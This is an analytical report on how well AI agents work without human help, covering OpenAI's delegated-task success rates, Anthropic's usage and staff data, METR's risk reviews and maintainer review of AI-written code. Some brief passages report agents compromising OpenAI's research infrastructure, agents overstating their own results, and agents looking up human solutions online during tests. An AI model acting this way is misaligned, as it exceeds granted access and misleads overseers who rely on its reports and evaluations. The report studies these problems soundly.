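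The human times also aren't directly comparable, because Kwa and colleagues timed people on many of METR's tasks, while OpenAI uses estimates. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows OpenAI's code, a two-hour task could take one of the people METR timed a day or more. METR also relied mostly on estimates for its newest and longest tasks, so there are few measured times where the two results differ most.

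METR also reports a separate horizon for each model. OpenAI's researchers use whichever model suits them at the time, which may be a cheaper one or one that the public can't use yet, so the October rates average over several models. These rates could rise just because researchers switched to a stronger model.

Most importantly, METR gives every model the same tasks. OpenAI's agents get the tasks that researchers decide to give them, and those decisions change.

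### What researchers choose to delegate

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise from March to October can't be taken as a measure of ability alone. If agents completed 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs, a team that delegated ten monitoring jobs and 90 serving-code jobs would see about 30 successes. If it later delegated 40 monitoring jobs and 60 serving-code jobs, it would see about 47 without any improvement in the agents.

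OpenAI classified its agents' text output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities. Writing research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, the work at which agents succeed most often.

OpenAI's impressions and data both indicate that researchers also delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. Harder tasks lower the success rate, even within a length group, so the figures may understate how much the agents improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger.

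Simple comparisons between months are especially doubtful because use of agents has grown so fast that people are almost certainly using them for different things. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at list prices. By October this had risen to $2,400, though part of the increase may come from more expensive models.

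The research itself also changed. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions, and teams had to rework how they ran experiments. Between January and September, contributions to safety and alignment work rose by 77%, partly because OpenAI moved staff into it. Some agents may have failed tasks because of the new restrictions, and others may have received tasks that nobody was delegating in March.

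A low success rate can be a sign that researchers find agents useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while describing it to an agent and checking the result would take 15 minutes. If the agent has a 46% chance of success, those 15 minutes save the researcher an average of 83 minutes of work. Delegating would still be worthwhile at a 10% chance of success, when it would save an average of 18 minutes of work. As agents take less time to supervise, researchers have reason to give them tasks they are unlikely to finish as well as tasks they can probably do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average, which makes it easy to try tasks that may well fail.

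Even so, the agents themselves probably improved. METR's horizons grew quickly over roughly the same period, and METR doesn't let anyone choose easier tasks for newer models. OpenAI could settle the question by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks, with the code and data as they were in March.

### Errors in judging outcomes and lengths

Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort low success rates. Suppose it mislabels 10% of unassisted successes and 10% of all other outcomes. If agents complete 4% of tasks alone, the classifier will identify most of those but also count about a tenth of the other 96% as unassisted successes. The measured rate would be 13%, which is OpenAI's figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks in March. With the same errors, October's 35% would correspond to a true rate of 31%, so the real improvement would be larger than the published one.

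The classifier's errors may not be so even. An agent often ends a session with an account of what it did, and a classifier that gives this account too much weight will count some failures as successes. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, both agents described their results as better than they were. If newer agents write more convincing accounts, such a classifier's success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI reduces this risk by calculating success rates only for tasks with a "ground truth outcome", meaning some evidence of what happened.

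That evidence can still come before anyone finds an error. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, as The Rundown AI reports, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and more corrections followed later in the month. Mathematicians were reading those papers closely, whereas an error in an internal data-processing script might go unnoticed for weeks after a classifier had marked the session as a success.

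Errors in estimating how long tasks would take a person probably make agents look better at long tasks than they are. In an invented example, researchers delegate 400 tasks that really take two to four hours and 100 that really take four to eight. Agents complete 46% of the shorter tasks and 20% of the longer ones. If a quarter of the shorter tasks get estimates that are too high, 100 of them end up in the long group. Even if OpenAI estimates the length of every long task correctly, that group now has 200 tasks and 66 successes, a rate of 33% instead of 20%, because there are more short tasks to misplace.

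If OpenAI's estimates of how long tasks take a person are too low for every task, agents are completing longer tasks than the group names suggest. For example, a job that OpenAI puts at three hours might take a person a whole day.

### The automated research intern

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It used the term for a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

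The published success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. Extending the October curve to a three-day task of 24 working hours gives an unassisted success rate of 13% to 17%, depending on the slope. This estimate is uncertain because it extends a line through only two points a long way. The rate would presumably have been lower in September.

But OpenAI defined its intern as working "under human direction", which allows for corrections along the way, and set no minimum success rate. An agent that finishes some three-day tasks after several hints would meet that definition. So the claim is consistent with the finding that most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed help, although a reader who knew only the word "automated" might expect the agent to work alone. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also cited that finding as a limit on the agents' autonomy,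 and added that OpenAI hadn't shown its scientific output growing in line with the time agents spend working.

"Intern" is a reasonable word for these agents, because human interns also get plenty of direction and work on problems that someone else chooses. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

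OpenAI's interviews with ten of its researchers for the November report had similar findings. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. Interviews with ten people at one company can't establish how good agents are at having ideas, but the complaints match what METR and Epoch AI found when they tested agents on open-ended work. A success rate for delegated tasks wouldn't show this weakness, because the researcher has usually had the idea before the task begins.

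Some other evidence that agents are useful doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers seem to be taking these problems to agents and getting good enough answers. Most of these problems probably take much less than a few days to solve, though.

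The intern's usefulness on longer tasks depends mostly on how much of a researcher's time it takes. A count of interventions doesn't measure this, because one intervention may be a single sentence and another an afternoon of debugging. An agent that turns three days of work into ten minutes of supervision is valuable even if it almost never finishes alone. In a survey of 101 people included in OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. People who spent most of their day rescuing agents would be unlikely to give up that many colleagues to keep them.

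## Anthropic's records of customer use and of its own research

Anthropic's customers give its Claude models a much wider range of work than OpenAI's researchers give their agents. In the January 2026 edition of its *Economic Index*, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated how success changes with task length across this work. The estimated success rate falls to 50% for tasks of 3.5 hours when customers' software sends Claude a single request, and for tasks of about 19 hours when people chat with Claude. Neither figure is a time horizon in METR's sense, and the 19-hour figure includes a lot of human help.

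### Two 50% points from customer data

Anthropic sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million exchanges from its API, which customers' programs use to send requests to Claude. All took place in one week of November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI, and judge whether Claude had succeeded.

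| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time for a person working with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Tasks handed over with minimal back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Task length at 50% success | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

To get the last row, Anthropic grouped the records by job task, using O\*NET, a US database of occupations. It averaged the length and success rate for each job task and fitted a straight line to the results. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with METR's 50% horizon of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time.

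Averaging in this way can hide how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The most common job task in both samples was correcting errors in software, which can take a minute or a week. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of nine such jobs that take a person one hour each, and fails at a tenth job that takes 31 hours. The averages are four hours and 72%, so the chart would show a high success rate at four hours even though none of the jobs took four hours.

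The line also overestimates the success rate of API requests, which averaged 1.7 hours and succeeded 49% of the time. If the middle of the shortest group is half an hour, the line falls by about 3.3 percentage points per hour and predicts 56% success at 1.7 hours. The likely reason for the difference is that the line gives rare kinds of work as much weight as common ones.

An API record may contain only part of a task, because Anthropic can't link API requests to one another and studies each request and response separately. If a customer's agent takes 30 steps to repair a program, each step may appear as its own record. Claude could judge a sensible tenth step a failure because the program is still broken, or a success because that step went well. The 3.5-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a task an agent can finish over many steps.

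### Why chat appears to last longer

The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai, the task length at which success would fall to 50%, comes from extending a very shallow line. If the line passes near the average conversation (3.1 hours and 67% success), success falls by only about one percentage point per hour, so small errors in the success rate change the estimate by hours. If Claude wrongly judged 5% of all the conversations to be successful, the true figure would be about 14 hours. The same error in the API data would lower the estimate from 3.5 hours to two.

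Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets users correct Claude along the way. In an invented example, a user wants a market analysis that takes eight steps, and Claude has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If any error spoils the result, Claude working alone will succeed 43% of the time. A user who checks every step and has Claude retry each failed step once raises the chance per step to 99%, if the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The chance of a good analysis then rises to 92%.

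This user has done much of the hard part of a long task by noticing errors before they spread. Claude's success would count in the Economic Index but not towards an unassisted success rate.

Conversations may also run long because they are going well. If Claude's first answer is useless, the user may give up, leaving a record of a short task that failed. If the answer is good, the user may ask for the next part, and then another, until the record shows many hours' worth of successful work. The success rate would then seem to fall slowly with task length even if Claude were poor at long tasks given to it all at once.

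In the March 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and get successful responses more often. Anthropic attributes this to habits and strategies that users develop. Selection could also explain some of the difference, since people who get good results from Claude are more likely to keep using it. But if users learn to get better results, part of the 19 hours is due to their skill.

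Like OpenAI's researchers, Anthropic's customers choose which tasks to give AI. Anthropic warns that a better model might not improve these results if people then give it harder work.

Claude's judgements are the other weak point. Anthropic compared them with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback, and used internal and artificial examples for the API. It claims only that the measures are directionally accurate. This is enough to support the finding that success falls as tasks get longer, but the figures of 3.5 and 19 hours should not be treated as precise.

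### How long Claude Code works between human turns

Anthropic's study of Claude Code shows more directly how long an agent goes without human input, although it measures run time rather than task length. The typical turn stayed under a minute over several months. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

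The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that models could already work more independently than users let them, and that users gradually came to trust them. This is plausible, but one turn in a thousand is a small and unusual part of the data, and a few people with ambitious projects could strongly affect it. Anthropic thinks changes in who used the product may also explain the later fall, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. In some long turns, the agent may also have been following the wrong approach.

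As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than check each action beforehand as new users do. The approval rates date from before August 2026, when Anthropic began to make an automated check the default.

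An interruption in 9% of turns can add up to a lot of help over a session. If the chance were the same in every turn, 61% of ten-turn sessions would include at least one interruption. That figure doesn't count corrections between turns, such as when a user waits for Claude Code to stop and then writes "you changed the wrong file."

Claude Code also stops by itself for human input, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason was offering a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), followed by collecting diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying vague or incomplete requests (13%), getting missing passwords or other access (12%), and getting approval for an action (11%).

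An agent that stops for a password may be able to do the rest of the task, but one that asks which of two designs to use is handing over a decision that may be the hardest part. METR's test agents have to make such decisions themselves, so they may fail tasks that Claude Code would complete after asking one question. They may also succeed at tasks where Claude Code would have asked an unnecessary question.

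People were less often involved in complex work in Anthropic's API data. Anthropic looked at individual tool calls, in which an agent takes an action such as running a command or sending a message. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for very simple goals, like editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for highly complex ones, like writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

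A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 puts average use at 20 hours per user per week. People can evidently use an agent for many hours a week even though it usually stops within a minute.

### Anthropic's own staff

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' most difficult tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

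Sessions averaged 3.3 interventions, so most probably still included some help. If interventions occurred at random, only about 4% of sessions would have had none. They probably cluster in difficult sessions, which would leave more sessions without any, but the average alone isn't enough to calculate how many.

Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is a very large improvement in a kind of work that the usual tests leave out, since test tasks tend to come with clear instructions. But the figure doesn't measure unassisted success. If staff were still intervening about three times per session, it would mostly reflect what Claude achieved with human help.

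The improvement was also large on a task with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. An agent can time the code after each change, so it gets the fast feedback that METR's evaluation-design task lacked.

In an earlier survey by Anthropic, its employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of it. They usually supervised Claude while it worked and checked the results. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the share they can fully delegate has probably risen. The difference between using an agent and delegating to it matters just as much for Anthropic's more recent figures.

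### Who writes the code and who steers it

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing that Infobae describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In May, Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (code accepted into Anthropic's main codebase).

These percentages measure only who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do, how many attempts it took or who found the mistakes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review the work instead of typing the code themselves.

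In a hypothetical example, an engineer used to spend six hours writing a new feature and four hours planning and reviewing it. Claude now writes 100% of the code in a few minutes, but the feature still takes four hours of the engineer's time. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

The percentage can also overstate Claude's share of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code measures quantity over quality. If Claude writes 90 of every 100 lines but uses twice as many lines as a person would, its 90 lines do the work of 45 human ones, and its share of the useful work is 45 out of 55, or 82%. That is still most of the work, so verbosity can't account for the shift to AI-written code. A more serious problem is that the percentage, even if accurate, doesn't measure how much Claude did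 without human help.

Google DeepMind published a figure that is closer to a measure of autonomy. In October 2026 it reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI nevertheless wrote most of the company's production code.

The remaining 12% isn't an unassisted success rate either, because failed attempts may never become code changes and so may be missing from the total. The changes also vary in length, so if the only ones agents made without help were routine updates, that 12% could represent a much smaller share of the work.

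The 88% may also make agents look less capable than they are, because the agents may not have needed all of the steering. If Google DeepMind also counts instructions given before the agent starts, the figure may include work that agents then finished alone. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks is higher than 12%, but OpenAI counts tasks that researchers gave to agents, including monitoring training runs, while Google DeepMind counts changes to code.

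### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Leading a research project is a higher standard than writing its code. Suppose a researcher suspects that the order of the training data affects a model's results, designs an experiment and asks Claude to program it. The researcher leads this project, even if Claude writes every line of code. In another project, the researcher asks Claude why a training run has become unstable. Claude comes up with possible causes, tests them and recommends a fix, while the researcher approves the computing time and checks the conclusion. One could reasonably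 say that Claude led the second project.

But Claude may not have done even the second project alone. The researcher might have ruled out one of the causes halfway through or noticed a faulty measurement. In the five-level scheme that Feng and colleagues proposed, an agent can lead while its user acts as a consultant or an approver, and neither level is fully autonomous. The share of work that Claude completed without intervention could therefore be lower than 26%. The 26% figure also doesn't show how long the tasks were.

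Claude's share of the work depends on whether it is measured in projects or in human time. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, and those 26 would take a person two hours each while the others would take ten. Claude's share would then be under 7% of the human time. If its projects took ten hours each and the others took two, its share would be 64%.

A category such as "led" can also exaggerate how suddenly Claude's role changed. If Claude's part in a typical project grew from slightly less than half to slightly more than half, a rater might move many projects from "led by people" to "led by Claude" at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change, but it doesn't mean Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

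### Why the ratings need outside checks

A model that rates Claude's work may share Claude's blind spots. Like OpenAI's classifier, it could trust an agent's flattering account of its own work too much. A rater that relies on written records would also miss ideas that people discussed in a meeting before anyone opened Claude, so it could credit Claude with an idea that a colleague suggested.

However, Claude tended to overstate human involvement when it rated API tool calls. If the raters of Anthropic's research have the same tendency, the 26% figure would be too low.

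The February figure limits how much of August's 26% simple mislabelling can explain. People led almost all the work in February, so if the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading even 5% of that work, Claude's share would have been about 5% rather than under 1%. For mislabelling to account for most of August's figure, the rater would have had to become much less accurate, which could happen if borderline cases became common or if Anthropic changed the rating model. In the Economic Index, Anthropic found that switching models can change classifications, though usually only modestly.

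Outside researchers could check the model's ratings by rating a random sample of projects from both months without seeing those ratings. They would need to interview the people involved as well as read the records, and to note every intervention. Rating February's projects again with August's model would show whether the rater had changed. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators are supposed to monitor measurements like this one, so they would be well placed to do this check.

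### METR's review of a staff survey

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it has become for outsiders to judge what agents do alone. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

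Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, and criticised the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Suppose Anthropic had asked 16 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a researcher's job, and all of them had said no. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 17% of all employees could still think the model was capable of it. Losing one answer would hardly change that limit, but it would matter if the person who didn't answer was the only one who might have said yes, because one well-informed exception could be more important than 15 general impressions.

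A larger survey would reduce random error but would not correct respondents' mistaken beliefs. METR pointed to its own earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In its trial with software developers, people believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down. Staff could also underrate a model, for instance if bad experiences with an older one had led them to stop giving AI long tasks.

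METR recommended more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence that would reveal progress earlier. To learn about task length, Anthropic could ask staff for the longest task they recently gave an AI agent without checking on it, then look at what happened to that task, so that it would have a verifiable case instead of a general opinion.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The lack of reports is weaker evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might not disclose it.

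### More access, but redacted evidence

By November, METR had far more to work with than a survey. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also interviewed staff.

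Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing everything would let others check METR's reasoning, but it might not settle how much Claude does without human help.

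On the same day, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither judgement establishes a task length, because agents can speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks while people make the decisions that connect them.

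METR came closest to judging autonomy directly when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's November release. METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It reached this view in September, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic, before finishing an assessment that drew on much more internal data.

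As with Mythos 5, METR did not rule out that Mythos 5.2 can finish some very long projects alone. It found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a program can check. It based this finding mainly on the model's strong performance at the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

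## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not accept

A program can check whether code works, but maintainers, the people who look after a software project, want more than that before they merge a change. In the larger of its two studies measuring how much automatic scoring and expert review differ, METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed their tests, even after adjusting for how often they reject human work.

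### The August 2025 study

In August 2025 METR published the first clear measurement. It gave an agent 18 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. Maintainers had already resolved each issue in 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR knew the times because the issues came from its trial of AI tools with experienced developers. The times therefore come from people who knew the code well, unlike METR's usual baseliners.

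The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simple ReAct scaffold. It started from the code as it stood before the human fix. METR then ran the tests that the human author had written for the same issue, which the agent couldn't see. In several runs the agent found the human solution on GitHub, which hosts both projects, and METR excluded those runs.

The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. That is roughly the rate expected of a model with a 50% horizon of about an hour, so the issues weren't unusually hard. METR staff then read one randomly chosen solution for each of 15 issues. They judged that all 15, including the four that had passed the tests, needed substantial extra work before the project could merge them.

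| Problem | In the 4 solutions that passed | In the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 50% | 64% |

Every solution had at least three of the five problems. Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, although four solutions are too few to compare precisely.

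METR staff compared the agent's code with the human version and roughly estimated how long a person would need to make each solution fit to merge. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for solutions that had already passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. The projects' maintainers had needed 78 minutes to write a change from scratch, so a passing solution still left about a third of the work to do. The maintainers might have made these repairs more quickly than METR estimated.

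The reviewers accepted none of the four passing solutions, but this is limited evidence against AI-written code. If maintainers would accept half of all passing code, they would reject all four solutions about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of these projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. The model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is nearly two years old.

### What the tests leave out

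SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI, the benchmark uses two kinds of tests. One kind fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it can catch a change that breaks something else. Neither kind covers documentation or style, and the second can only catch damage to parts of the project that already have tests.

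For one stdlib-js issue in the August study, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which computers often store in several pieces. Its function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it worked exactly like the human-written one. But the agent had written its own code for counting characters when the project already had a function for that. The duplication does no harm at first, though any later fix to the project's function won't carry over to the agent's code. The agent had also added unnecessary checks, and its tests, documentation and formatting fell short. METR thought the repairs would take 15 minutes.

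Newer models make similar mistakes. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the agent had to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the project. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others the old way. Users would see the same text, but if the project later changed the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each warning would go there. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason to reject the change.

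Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that is just as good may fail them, which makes automatic scores too low. METR's second study suggests that tests reject good code much less often than they accept bad code in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had screened for faulty tests. The two errors therefore probably don't cancel out.

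### Maintainers review AI and human changes blind

For that study, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The five models that wrote the changes ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or request revisions, and gave their main reason.

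METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each change. As a control, it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. Blinding matters because many programmers are harder on AI code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% had less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had already passed automated checks. For a change that only adds tests, 79.5% said they would probably accept a human's version without further explanation, compared with 61.5% for an AI's.

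The blinding wasn't perfect, because AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer could remember a human change that the project had merged. Recognising either kind of code would probably make the gap between human and AI code look larger than it is.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides the acceptance rates for AI code by 0.68. With this adjustment, the share of AI solutions that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

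About 58% of the AI solutions passed the tests, but maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the AI solutions, or 33% after the adjustment. So maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI solutions that passed, compared with 68% of the human solutions.

METR counted every solution that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

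Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the issue or broke other code, and others only violated the project's standards. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality, so poor quality isn't a fixed weakness of AI-written code. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had one reviewer, so it's hard to separate the project's standards from that person's strictness.

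METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (early version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR is confident that expert review gives much shorter horizons, but the exact numbers are uncertain. SWE-bench gives human times only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to estimate some horizons. The maintainers' column also appears to use their raw decisions, without the adjustment for rejected human work, which would make those horizons too short.

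The results also don't show whether the gap is growing. On average, the adjusted share that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. But when METR included only models that were the best when they were released, the difference shrank to about four points a year, with a standard error of twelve.

### How losing half the passes shrinks a horizon

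Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell to about a sixth of its length under expert review, although maintainers rejected far less than five-sixths of the code that passed. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest loss of successes can greatly shorten the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 makes a convenient example. Suppose reviewers reject half of the solutions that pass, and that this share is the same at every task length:

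| Task length | Passes the tests | Passes and reviewers accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 95% | 47.5% |
| 18 min | 90% | 45% |
| 1 h 10 min | 80% | 40% |
| 11 h 59 min | 50% | 25% |

The last column never reaches 50%, however short the task, so the agent has no 50% horizon under expert review. It still does acceptable work on a quarter of 12-hour tasks.

The horizon depends heavily on the share of passing solutions that reviewers accept. If they accept 60%, the agent needs an 83% chance of passing the tests to have a 50% chance of acceptance, and the horizon is 48 minutes. If they accept 75%, the horizon is 3 hours 44 minutes. Comparing success rates at a given task length is therefore safer than converting review results into a horizon.

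These numbers are not an estimate for Opus 4.6. The reduction by half comes from older models making small fixes to Python projects, and some of METR's horizon tasks require a result, such as a faster program, that is useful even without good documentation.

The discount probably also varies with task length, since a long change gives a reviewer more to object to. The human solutions in the SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study, where no AI solution was good enough. This is weak evidence because the reviewers and models also differed. But if reviewers are more lenient with short changes, the agent would still have a 50% horizon and would succeed on fewer than 25% of day-long tasks.

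### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication on models released since mid-2026 is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu and colleagues had more than 20 open-source maintainers turn work on their own projects into tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed what a solution must do before they would merge it and what would merely make it better, such as readable code. A solution that misses any essential criterion scores zero, and the others get a weighted share of the points. Tests and other programs apply most of the criteria and an AI model judges style and design, so the maintainers don't read each solution.

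In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Scores have risen since. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the harder second version. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on the second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that, from version 1.1 onwards, a run scores zero if the agent unfairly looks up the solution online. METR had to check for this by hand in its August study.

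A mergeable solution can still lose points for minor faults, so the share of solutions that meet all the essential criteria must be at least as high as the score. By Cognition's criteria, then, Opus 5.5 wrote mergeable code at least 45.5% of the time. That is far higher than none in 15, though the tasks and graders differ. But some of the failures are solutions that don't work, so the score doesn't show what share of test-passing code a maintainer would reject.

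Cognition says models still struggle with unwritten requirements. For instance, a user reports a bug in one part of a program, and the agent fixes it there but leaves the same bug in a similar part.

In real projects, maintainers often accept agents' code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the changes it examined, in which agents reorganised existing code. This is much higher than the 40% in METR's review, probably because people choose which tasks to give an agent, discard some bad attempts and ask for corrections. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from a code-quality checker, often while removing old ones.

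Maintainers also accept some code that doesn't do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to fix performance problems. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they didn't show that the fix worked. Expert review catches faults that tests miss, but it doesn't replace measuring a program's speed.

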